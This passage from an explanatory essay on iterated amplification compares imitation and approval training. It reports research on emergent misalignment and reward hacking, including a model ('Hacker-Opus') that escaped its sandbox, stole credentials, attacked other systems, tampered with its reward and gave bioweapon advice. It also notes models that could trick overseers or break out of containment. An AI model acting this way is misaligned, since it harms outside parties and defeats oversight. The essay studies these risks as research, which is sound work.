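Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is a reliable channel. Most experiments on openly available models use LoRA, which saves computation by training a small add-on to a model's weights instead of the weights themselves. As Nief and colleagues increased the size of the add-on, the effect rose and then fell. One student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, 50.4% with a medium-sized add-on and 10.3% with the largest. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the context, since the medium-sized add-on gave only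 12.9% when they removed the model's usual opening instructions before asking about animals.

Askin and colleagues used LoRA too, so their figures might not hold for full training. Nief and colleagues studied preferences that came from an instruction and found no effect in Llama 3.1, while Askin and colleagues found a large effect there with teachers misaligned through training. The two groups may be measuring partly different things. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) produced subliminal learning in seven new tasks, which suggests it isn't limited to a few odd cases.

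A model that copies a visible flaw in its demonstrations can also develop much broader flaws than the demonstrator has. Askin and colleagues describe earlier work on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained only to write insecure code went on to endorse AI dominance and extremist politics. This is a problem for the simple argument for imitation, because the model copied its examples well and still endorsed views that a programmer who writes insecure code may not hold.

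### What does a model learn from cheating?

Approval training could lead to similar spreading if M learns to exploit its overseer's mistakes. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, reports that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks in the company's real training environments also became misaligned in unrelated situations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, reproduces part of this result without using Anthropic's environments.

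In a larger follow-up from Anthropic, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model the size of Claude Opus, one of the company's larger models, in 80 production environments that they knew it could cheat in. They called the result Hacker-Opus. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one test, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset and decided against it on ethical grounds. Hacker-Opus went ahead with an attack after checking that the target seemed real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when a grader would reward it for doing so. The same model never carried out unauthorised attacks before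 this training.

Hacker-Opus seemed to aim for a high score on its current task, and often wrote this in its reasoning. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or earn rewards beyond that task. When there was no clear grader, it seemed aligned, so ordinary tests of its behaviour would probably have missed the problem.

In one sense, Hacker-Opus was inner-aligned, because training rewarded high scores and the model learned to pursue them. A perfectly inner-aligned model in approval-based amplification would also pursue its overseer's approval, and Hacker-Opus shows how badly this can go when the grader is easy to cheat. But it does not show that approval-based amplification would have the same result. Hacker-Opus could take long sequences of actions, and its graders had known weaknesses, whereas M would write one answer for an overseer meant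 to improve along with it. Qi and colleagues also did not report an imitation-trained model for comparison.

They tentatively suggest that reward hacking contributed to recent incidents in which AI models attacked real systems during tests. Anthropic is more cautious about four such incidents involving its Claude models. In the worst, the model kept insisting that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it was not. Anthropic found no single cause for this biased reasoning, which did not become more common during reinforcement learning. Its tests before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

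Højmark and colleagues propose a more direct way to test whether a model is pursuing its grader's approval. They give versions of the model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards and see whether their behaviour changes to match. A model that simply copies its overseer should react much less than one that seeks a high score. But a strong reaction would not show whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim.

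## How have later proposals combined imitation and approval?

Training on approval can produce good answers the overseer would never have written, but imitation is easier to reason about. Most combinations therefore use approval to improve the model and imitation to limit how far it can optimize for a high score.

### A different signal for each question

William Saunders (William_S) suggested in 2019 that M could learn to answer some questions from examples and others from scores. Applied to the transit designs, his scheme would look like this:

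- **"Which design is better?"** M learns to give the answer that the overseer scores highest.
- **"How good is this recommendation?"** M learns to copy the overseer, who asks for the most useful information before answering.
- **"What is the most useful information about this recommendation?"** M learns to give the information that the overseer finds most useful.

M could also learn from both signals on the same question, starting from the overseer's examples and improving through the overseer's scores. Saunders thought such a system might learn to split up problems better than the people who gave the original demonstrations. He was most optimistic about mixtures like this for getting a system to do a task well. But he warned that many updates could take M far from those demonstrations, so developers might want to limit how far it moves.

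Combining imitation and approval does not remove all the searching inside the overseer. Under Saunders's scheme, M still searches for the information that looks most useful, so it could still select the tidy but misleading list of three cheap projects.

Hubinger suggested a scheme with only one search, whereas one answer in the earlier example of an approval-maximisation tree depended on 21. Developers first use imitative amplification to train a model that approximates HCH, then train a second model to give the answers that the first would rate highest. If all goes well, the second model gives the answer HCH would most approve of, since every helper behind the score answers as a human would. The HCH model could also judge a debate between two other models.

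The second model can still find answers that would fool HCH, as well as answers that fool only the imperfect copy of it.

### Adding a reward and fading it out

Developers can also train one model on both signals at once:

*total loss = imitation loss − w × average reward*

The weight w sets how much the reward matters. In the version Hubinger describes, the reward depends on how well a human does at some task with M's help, so M gets more reward by giving the human useful answers. Developers then gradually reduce w to zero, which Hubinger calls *annealing*. Only the imitation loss then remains, so a perfectly trained model again satisfies M = Amp(M), and the limit is HCH, as with imitation alone. If developers faded out the imitation loss instead, the limit would be whatever behaviour gets the most reward.

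In the transit example, suppose the overseer still writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.700, 0.299 and 0.001, and the reward is its approval score. With w = 10, the optimal M gives C about 45% of the time. This falls to 0.13% with w = 1 and returns to 0.1% with w = 0. With perfect training, fading w to 0 would therefore undo everything M had learned about C from the reward, unless the overseer had itself started to recommend C in the meantime.

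The reward is therefore meant to help M reach HCH faster without changing that target. Hubinger expects this to work only if doing well at the rewarded task correlates with imitating well. He thinks language tasks such as debate are good candidates.

In practice, fading out the reward might not undo everything M learned from it. Hubinger notes that M could learn to trick the human if its reward depends on changing what the human does. A model that picked up hidden aims this way could still imitate perfectly well as developers faded out the reward. But M would also have to learn to present information clearly, which could make it easier to oversee.

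*Synthesizing amplification and debate* works out one version in detail. Two copies of Amp(M) take turns arguing about a question. After each argument, Amp(M) decides whether the question has a good enough answer. Once it does, Amp(M) judges which side helped more, and M receives a reward based on that judgment. M also learns to imitate what Amp(M) said at each step.

Developers could add the two losses, treat good imitation as a constraint, or include it in the reward. They can return to pure imitation by fading out the debate reward or by ending every debate after one argument. One advantage is that the system would debate only when the first answer was not good enough.

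One commenter doubted that this would keep the benefits of debate. The case for debate depends on both sides playing to win, but here M's advice reaches the debate through a human who is not playing to win. In the commenter's example, M advises a rock-paper-scissors player who plays rock a third of the time when told to play paper. The best strategy is to play each move equally often, so M should recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%. M would be compensating for the human's habits, which conflicts with training it to answer as the human would. The post's author was not very worried, because the plan was to end up with imitation anyway.

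### Learning from an agent and then discarding it

Another of Hubinger's proposals keeps the reward out of M's training. Developers train M alongside an agent that learns a task by ordinary reinforcement learning. M learns to imitate Amp(M) and to tell the human whatever they need to predict the agent's actions and their effects. After training, developers throw the agent away and use only M.

If the agent discovers that transit design C scores well, M has to help the human understand why the agent chose it. A human who understands this might notice that the design exploits a mistake in the scoring. They could then predict the agent's choice of C without recommending C themselves. This is an advantage over copying the agent's answers. If HCH can predict the agent fully, or if developers phase out the prediction task, perfect training still leads to HCH.

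However, some of the agent's skill may be impossible to explain to a person, even with M's help. The agent is also dangerous while it exists. Hubinger warns that it could choose its actions to influence what M learns, or break out of its restricted environment. Amp(M) therefore has to inspect the agent throughout training, although learning to predict the agent should make Amp(M) better at inspecting it.

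### Staying close to the imitator

Developers can instead keep the reward and limit how far it moves the model. They start from an imitation-trained model, the *base policy*, and then train M for approval with a penalty on its KL divergence from that base:

*objective = average score − β × KL divergence of M from the base*

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. We can work out exactly what a perfectly trained M would do. Let p₀(A) be the base policy's probability of answer A, p(A) be M's probability, and s(A) be the score. Writing out the KL divergence gives:

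*objective = average over M's answers of [s(A) − β ln(p(A) / p₀(A))]*

The score s(A) is the same as β ln(exp(s(A)/β)), so it can move inside the logarithm:

*objective = −β × average of ln(p(A) / [p₀(A) × exp(s(A)/β)])*

The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution, but it does not add up to one. Let Z be its sum over all answers, and let p\*(A) = p₀(A) × exp(s(A)/β) / Z. Then:

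*objective = β ln Z − β × KL divergence of M from p\**

Z does not depend on M, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero. This happens when M's probabilities equal p\*. Each answer's probability is then proportional to its base probability times exp(score/β).

The table applies this to the transit example, with scores of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.95.

| β | A | B | C | KL from the base (nats) |
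|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1 | 74.0% | 25.9% | 0.1% | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 94.0% | 5.4% | 0.6% | 0.2 |
| 0.02 | 27.9% | under 0.01% | 72.1% | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | under 0.01% | 99.98% | 6.9 |

Setting β = 0.1 looks like a sensible compromise, because M mostly stops giving B, the answer the overseer rates lowest, and still rarely gives C. With β = 0.01, M almost always gives C. The switch happens quite suddenly, at a β of about 0.023. Developers who do not know whether C is an excellent idea or a persuasive mistake cannot tell whether to set β above or below that value.

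If scores lie between 0 and 1, the penalty also prevents any answer from becoming more than exp(1/β) times as likely as under the base. For β = 0.1 the limit is about 22,000, so an answer that the base would give once in a billion attempts could appear at most once in about 45,000. For β = 0.01 the limit has 44 digits, which is too large to offer practical protection.

As with the overseer's drafts, selection compounds if each round of amplification uses the previous round's model as its base and the scores do not change. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(s(A)/β), so ten rounds with β = 0.1 have the same effect as one round with β = 0.01. Although each round looks cautious, after ten rounds M gives C 99.98% of the time. Using the original base in every round would prevent this but also limit how much M could learn from better overseers.

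### Choosing at random from the best answers

The quantilization that Wei Dai suggested for the overseer's search can also limit approval training. Jessica Taylor introduced the idea in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). She worried that a system told to maximise a measure will ignore everything the measure leaves out. For example, a system trying to make money on the stock market might accidentally cause a crash. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe the broader aim as designing systems that pursue their goals "without trying too hard".

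Here the *quantilizer* picks from the top fraction q of the base policy's answers. In the transit example, C makes up the top 0.1% and A comes next. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore gives C 1% of the time, one with q = 0.01 gives it 10% of the time, and one with q = 0.001 always gives it.

Since no answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely, there is a bound on harm that holds even if the overseer does not recognise the harm at all:

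*quantilizer's expected harm ≤ base policy's expected harm / q*

Suppose C would cause $1 billion of hidden damage and the other designs would cause none. The base policy recommends C once in 1,000 attempts, so its expected damage is $1 million per recommendation. With q = 0.01, the bound on the quantilizer's expected damage is $100 million, and the quantilizer reaches that bound because C has the highest score. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the base policy is already very unlikely to do serious harm. Developers would also have to give up most of the benefit of a rare, excellent answer, since the quantilizer limits its probability in the same way as that of a rare mistake.

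### What if the base policy is only an imitation?

Both limits measure distance from the base policy, but we want M to stay close to the trusted people the base policy imitates. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this difference can be crucial.

Suppose the overseer never gives a certain harmful answer, but the imitator gives it one time in 1,000. The imitator is still very good, with a KL divergence of only 0.001 nats between the overseer and the imitator. If M also gives the harmful answer one time in 1,000, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the overseer is infinite because the overseer never gives that answer.

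An imitator might give too much probability to harmful answers because it should be unsure what people would do in a new situation. One hypothesis is that the overseer behaves normally until some event that has never happened, and then does whatever earns the most reward. This fits the existing data as well as the ordinary hypothesis does, so the data cannot rule it out. An ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every possible program and favours short ones, therefore has to give it some weight.

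If describing the event and the new behaviour takes 30 bits, the weight is roughly 2⁻³⁰. Making the new behaviour certain once the event occurs would then add only about 21 nats to M's KL divergence. M incurs this divergence only once and can then maximise its reward indefinitely. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

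They also tested the language model Mixtral. One copy played a student, and another played a teacher. The teacher earned a reward between 0 and 1 depending on how positive each of the student's replies sounded, and had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5 each time. Short turns also left room for more rewards. Most of the KL divergence came at the beginning, because once the silence had started, the base model also gave continued silence a high probability. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same thing less reliably. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversations above those of the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

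A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a one-in-22,000 event certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations Mixtral had learned from contained a teacher who kept answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The trained teacher had probably moved further from real people than from the model of them. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget, so the total divergence matters more than the average per word.

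This experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that training can easily push a model into simple behaviour that people would not show, but the behaviour was harmless, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator. The problem still matters for amplification because later rounds are meant to answer questions unlike any people have answered before.

Cohen and colleagues propose a *pessimistic* imitator as the base. It gives each answer the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the overseer gives it. If one such hypothesis is that the overseer would never recommend C, C gets a probability of zero, so M can never recommend it. The probabilities may add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the model asks a human for help. With high probability, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the overseer.

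Amplification already has a human available, so an imitator that asks for help would fit in naturally. But nobody has a practical way to build one, and its caution would exclude many good new ideas.

### Scoring the model's own words by the teacher's probabilities

*On-policy distillation* combines the two signals more closely, because the student writes the answer and the teacher's probabilities determine the score for each word:

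*reward for a word = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)*

As *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains, the reward is positive if the teacher finds the word more likely than the student does, and negative otherwise. Adding up the rewards for a whole answer A gives ln p_T(A) − ln p(A), where p_T is the teacher's probability and p the student's. The average of this over the student's answers is:

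*average reward = −KL divergence of the student from the teacher*

The student therefore earns the most by matching the teacher's probabilities exactly, which makes this a form of imitation. We can also split the average reward into two parts:

*average reward = average of ln p_T(A) + entropy of the student*

*Entropy* measures how varied the student's answers are, so it works like the variety bonus in the earlier inverse reinforcement learning example. Without it, the student maximises the log-probability of the student's answer under the teacher. This is approval maximisation with an overseer that approves of answers it would probably have written itself. With or without the entropy term, the student does not learn to prefer transit answer C, because the teacher's probabilities do not measure how highly it would rate an answer it hardly ever writes.

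A student trained only to copy a teacher's finished answers may not learn what to do after a mistake the teacher would never make. On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on the situations its own outputs lead to. But it does not help with Christiano's block-stacking robot, because it minimises the same divergence that was lowest when the robot nearly always let the pile collapse.

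Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, reports that the technique greatly reduces the computation needed for training. The company first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on solutions to 400,000 problems, which brought it to 60% on a mathematics competition. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. Thinking Machines estimates that continuing to copy finished solutions would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation. It also cites results from the developers of the Qwen3 models. Starting from a model that scored 55.0%, they reached 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, but 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation.

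These comparisons slightly overstate distillation's advantage, because distillation needs a good teacher, which must be trained first. Another of the company's experiments suggests how the two kinds of training might be combined. The company trained a model by reinforcement learning and then used the result to teach the original model. The student caught up with its teacher in 7 to 10 times fewer steps than the reinforcement learning had taken. In the company's interpretation, reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, while distillation only has to learn the strategy that the search found.

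Thinking Machines calls the teacher's score "unhackable" because the student can score well only by behaving in ways to which the teacher assigns high probability, but likely behaviour can still be incorrect. In one example, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for melting. The teacher penalised the words where the reasoning first went wrong, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from what came before. An overseer scoring the whole answer would have marked it wrong.

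The teacher may also give poor guidance on text it would never have written. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore treats the teacher's probabilities as a reward and argues that developers need to check how reliable that reward is on the student's answers. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) examines a different problem, in which the learning signal vanishes.

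### A model that teaches itself

On-policy distillation is hard to use with an amplified overseer because the teacher has to supply a probability for every word, and nobody can calculate how likely a human with several assistants was to write a particular word. A second model could predict the human's words, as in the 2018 experiments, or M could be its own teacher.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) give one copy of a model a question and an expert's answer, and give a second copy only the question. The second copy writes an answer, and training moves its word probabilities towards those of the first. The expert's answer therefore affects the second copy only through the first copy's probabilities. This resembles amplification because a model with help trains the same model to work without it. In amplification, the help could be the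 overseer's answer or the subanswers used to produce it.

The first experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model. On a task that required choosing the right software tool, it succeeded 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time when shown a demonstration. Shenfeld and colleagues read 50 of its explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them, so it was not merely copying. The model with a demonstration was also closer to the original model (0.68 nats) than one trained directly on the demonstrations (1.26 nats).

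| Accuracy after training | Copying the examples | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions about new facts | 80% | 89% |
| Questions that use those facts indirectly | 80% | 98% |
| Medical questions (31.2% before training) | 23.5% | 43.7% |

The medical test used a different model that normally reasons at length, but the examples contained only final answers. Copying them made the model reason more briefly and perform worse. Self-distillation also caused much less forgetting of earlier skills. The student improved less when Shenfeld and colleagues trained it on text written by the same teacher, which suggests that learning from its own attempts was important.

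The method depends on how well the model can use a demonstration. It did worse than ordinary copying with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by four points with 7 billion parameters and by seven with 14 billion. It also took about four times as long. The student sometimes began its answers with phrases like "Based on the text" when there was no text, because the teacher had been given one. An amplified model might similarly refer to subanswers it was never given, or pick up less visible patterns from its teacher.

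LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes ready-made software that can train a student model on a teacher's probabilities alone or combine them with a reinforcement learning reward. In a test using only the teacher's probabilities, a 35-billion-parameter model learned to reason more briefly without losing accuracy, although it received no reward for solving the problems.

### Going beyond the teacher

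Distillation can also strengthen the effects of approval training. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that on-policy distillation is the same as maximising a reward with a KL penalty. The reward is ln(p_T(A) / p₀(A)), which measures how much more likely an answer is under the teacher than under some reference model, and β is 1. They then multiply the reward by a number λ, so that the best student has:

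*p(A) proportional to p₀(A) × (p_T(A) / p₀(A))^λ*

With λ = 1, the student matches the teacher. With λ above 1, it continues past the teacher in the direction the teacher had moved from the reference model. With λ below 1, it ends up between the reference model and the teacher. *iSDFT* (2026) similarly treats matching the teacher completely as one extreme, and limits the teacher's influence during self-distillation.

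Yang and colleagues took several teachers, each trained by reinforcement learning on a different kind of task from the same starting model, and combined their skills in one student. With λ above 1, the student consistently outperformed all of its teachers on tests of mathematics and programming. None of the other methods they compared did this.

If the teacher instead learned from an overseer's approval, with the original imitator as both its base and the reference model, the teacher's probabilities are proportional to p₀(A) × exp(s(A)/β), and the student's are proportional to p₀(A) × exp(λs(A)/β). Raising λ is therefore equivalent to weakening the original KL penalty. In the transit example, a teacher trained with β = 0.1 recommends C only 0.6% of the time, but a student trained from it with λ = 5 recommends C 72% of the time. This can happen without the overseer scoring another answer,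 so people may not notice the change until they read the student's answers.

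## What have experiments with the two signals found?

The first experiments with iterated amplification, in 2018, used only imitation. Later ones used both signals, usually imitation first and approval second, and a few compared the two directly. The results depend heavily on how much data each method gets and which model the data comes from.

### Five puzzles with a program as the human

Christiano and colleagues trained M on five algorithmic tasks. In one, M is given a rule for rearranging 64 items and has to compute where an item ends up after repeating the rearrangement up to 63 times. In others, it finds the shortest path through a network or computes the value of a variable that depends on other variables.

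A program took the human's place and split each question. To find where an item goes in ten rounds, it asked M where the item would be after five, then where an item starting from that position would be after another five. The program could look up the effect of a single round but had no access to the answers to full questions. Training began with problems of size 8 and moved to larger ones each time M could predict at least 85% of its training answers.

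M learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model that learned from correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the program, depending on the task, because splitting a question is much simpler than answering it and a second model soon learned to do the splitting. Amplification needed about twice as much computation per question, since the amplified system had to work out an answer before M could copy it.

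Mistakes can build up in this process. If M is right 95% of the time on each of two subquestions, and its errors are independent, the program gets both subanswers right only about 90% of the time. In the experiments, the amplified system was slightly less accurate on questions at one level than M was at the level below. M could still become very accurate because the program always split questions correctly and every question had an exact answer, neither of which would be true for people comparing transit designs.

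### Summarising books with both signals

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used imitation and approval to train models to summarize books. Their labellers took over 12 hours on average to read a whole book, and another hour to write a summary.

A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages. M, a version of GPT-3, summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. Labellers supervised each step by reading only the text M had been given, so at the higher levels they relied on M's summaries instead of the book. They either wrote a summary for M to copy or chose the better of two that M had written. A reward model learned from these choices, and M then trained against it with a KL penalty. Training was myopic, since each summary was rewarded only for its own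 score.

The final test used 40 popular books from 2020, none of which M had seen in training. Two people read each book and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but its summaries were on average still much worse than those written by people. At 175 billion parameters, the models trained on both signals clearly beat those trained only to copy, but the difference was smaller at 6 billion.

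This test gave approval an advantage, because the models trained on approval had also trained on much more data. Wu and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test, using the smaller model and only the first passages of each book. The same labellers supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons. A demonstration took them about 6.5 minutes, including reading time, and each comparison took about 1.8 minutes when they made three for the same passage. The table uses these times to estimate the total labour.

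| | Smaller datasets | Larger datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 10,000 demonstrations (1,080 hours) | 20,000 demonstrations (2,170 hours) |
| Imitation, then approval | 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons (690 hours) | 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons (1,380 hours) |
| Which gave better summaries? | About equal | Imitation, then approval |

Training with approval took about a third less labour in both cases, and with the larger datasets it also produced better summaries. Because every approval-trained model was first trained by imitation, these results support adding approval to imitation rather than replacing imitation with it. Labellers could also read each passage in full, so their judgements were more reliable than they would be on a question too large for a human to work through.

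Training at the higher levels was much less successful. Models trained on the whole tree did no better than models trained only on the start of each book, and the last large model trained on the whole tree was worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not explain this and did not rule out a bug. One possible cause is that labellers agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, in which case M's poor summaries were making its own training signal worse.

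For example, in *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, meaning for a dance, but the passage alone does not make this clear. M wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A labeller further up the tree, who sees only M's summary, cannot notice the mistake. They might repeat it in a demonstration or approve of it in a comparison, so neither signal would correct it.

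Wu and colleagues also tried starting each round of reinforcement learning from the previous round's model. At some point M developed a strong preference for summaries beginning with a character's name and the word "reflects". They went back to starting each round from the latest imitator. Wolf and colleagues later found, similarly, that restarting was safest.

The researchers never trained a single model to summarise a whole book in one go, which would have been the distillation step. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens, or word pieces, at a time. Current models can read an entire novel at once, so length is no longer an obstacle. Later work has replaced much of the human labour, first with judgements by AI systems and then, for mathematics and programming, with automatic checks.

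### Copying revised answers, then learning from AI preferences

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained Anthropic's models to be less harmful without any human labels for harm. People supplied only a short list of principles and a few worked examples. The method has two stages:

1. **Imitation.** A model that tries to be helpful answers a harmful request, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticises its answer according to one of the principles and rewrites it. After four rounds of this on each of 182,831 requests, a pretrained model learns to copy the rewritten answers.
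2. **Approval.** The resulting model writes two answers to each request, and another model picks the one that better fits a principle. A preference model learns from these choices, together with 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness, and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers compared the models in conversation. The first stage made the pretrained model both more helpful and less harmful, but the resulting model was still more harmful than one trained by reinforcement learning on human judgements of helpfulness and harm. The second stage made the model significantly less harmful than either of these, without much loss of helpfulness.

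Part of this advantage may come from a change in the instructions. The crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that engaged with the request over equally harmless refusals, while the older human judgements had probably rewarded refusing. When Bai and colleagues ran the second stage of training for too long, the model became overly harsh or told almost everyone who made a harmful request that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

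The first stage was partly meant to make the second easier. Copying the revisions made suitable answers common before reinforcement learning began, so training did not depend on finding rare ones, like answer C in the transit example, by chance.

In Constitutional AI, as in amplification, a model with help trains a model to do without it. But the help may have mattered less than one would expect, because the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised their answers about as well without writing any. The results also can't show which signal is better, because the second stage built on the first and used a different judge. Bai and colleagues would have needed to compare the second stage with a second round of imitation.

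### Does a model that copies learn the general rule?

Many recent studies compare *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to copy example answers, with reinforcement learning. The reward usually comes from a program that checks whether the final answer is correct. This removes most of the risk that the model will exploit a judge's mistakes, so the studies can show how well each signal teaches a skill, but not how safe approval would be with a fallible overseer.

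Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter model on two tasks and then tested it under changed rules. In a card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave directions such as "north" in training but had to use ones such as "left" in the test. The instructions always stated the current rule. The table shows the percentage of correct solutions in the card game and of correct steps in navigation under the new rules.

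| | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The model trained to imitate examples probably kept outputting "north" when it should have output "left". *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes this kind of failure to training examples that always use the same instructions. When the instructions varied and the examples included step-by-step reasoning, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's tests.

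The amount of data matters too. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that comparisons often give reinforcement learning far more to learn from. In their own set-up, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each mathematics problem, while imitation used one correct solution. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8, and imitation did worse. Imitation nearly matched reinforcement learning when given about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had produced. It fully matched it when they added about 98,000 *incorrect* solutions, perhaps because many of these still contained useful steps.

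Imitation did best, and beat reinforcement learning, when 90% of the solutions came from the model that reinforcement learning had trained and 10% from a larger model. This shows that imitation can pass on what reinforcement learning has discovered, but someone had to run the reinforcement learning first. Writing 138,000 solutions would also be a lot of work for an amplified overseer. Hou and colleagues found that larger datasets helped partly because they included more of the rare ways to solve a problem, so a small number of good answers might not be enough.

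The studies also differ in the order in which they use the two signals. Chu and colleagues followed the usual order of imitation and then reinforcement learning, because imitation taught the model to write answers in a consistent format. Hou and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, then trained a fresh copy of that model to imitate the result, as Thinking Machines did.

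Imitation may also look worse than it is if training stops too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to copy long solutions to about 20,000 mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, it had improved a lot at mathematics but little or not at all at many other tasks. After eight passes, its score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%, and its programming score from 37.5% to 55.1%. Performance on such tasks often fell before it rose, so stopping early would have suggested that imitation didn't generalise. Weaker models benefited much less and seemed to learn mainly to write at length.

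The same training made the models less safe, although the examples were all about mathematics. The models answered harmful requests after producing reasoning that justified doing so, for instance that the answer was "for educational purposes". Safety fell much less when the examples left out the long reasoning. Ren and colleagues did not train a model by reinforcement learning for comparison, so it is unclear whether approval would have avoided this.

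### Which signal makes a model forget more?

In iterated amplification, M has to stay good at simple subquestions while it learns harder ones, or the overseer will get worse. Fine-tuning can badly damage old skills. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that after an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on nutrition questions, the share of non-food queries it acknowledged fell from 99.6% to 10.7%.

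In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models on mathematics, science questions, software tools and a robot task, with many different settings. When the two methods reached the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old skills much better than imitation. The best predictor of forgetting was how far training had moved the model from the original, measured by KL divergence on the new task.

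They explored why by training a small network to respond to a picture of an even digit with any even digit, and to a picture of an odd digit with any odd one. Suppose that before this training, the network responds to a picture of an even digit with 8 half the time, 0 a tenth of the time, and an odd digit otherwise. The smallest correction is to drop the odd digits, which raises the probability of 8 to 83% and of 0 to 17%. Reinforcement learning tends towards corrections like this, because it reinforces correct answers the network already gives. But the labels for imitation might all be 0, and copying them would require a much larger change.

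When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels closest to the network's original behaviour, a network trained by imitation forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Imitating a model trained with reinforcement learning gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning. The answers a model learns to give therefore seem to matter more than the signal used to train it.

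*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) goes further, arguing that much of the forgetting comes from poor training settings. In one test on software tools, smaller updates and smaller batches of data lowered imitation's performance on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more of the old skills. In another, imitation matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting. Well-chosen settings also made ordinary imitation competitive with the self-distillation method from the previous section, though self-distillation was less sensitive to the settings.

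*RL's Razor* also compared many settings, so these results don't simply overturn it. Joshi and colleagues based their main comparisons on the set-ups of two other papers. They also had only 97 test questions for software tools, and they used the same questions to choose the settings and report the results. Still, developers who select a model only for its performance on the new task may accept a lot of forgetting for very little gain. In amplification, they would need to keep testing M on the simple subquestions from earlier rounds.

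### Turning a team of models into one

*AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the structure of amplification. Five copies of a model debate a problem, reading and correcting each other's reasoning over several rounds. A single, usually smaller model then learns from the debates in one of three ways. It can copy the reasoning that led to the right answer, or copy several different solutions from each debate. It can also write its own solutions and train on them by reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has learned from the debates to score individual steps of reasoning.

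Training improved a single model's performance by 4.8% on average, which left it only slightly behind the debating team. Gains were smaller, usually 1–3%, on kinds of problem the model had not trained on. The reinforcement learning version improved consistently, while the two copying versions helped only on some datasets and sometimes got worse with more data.

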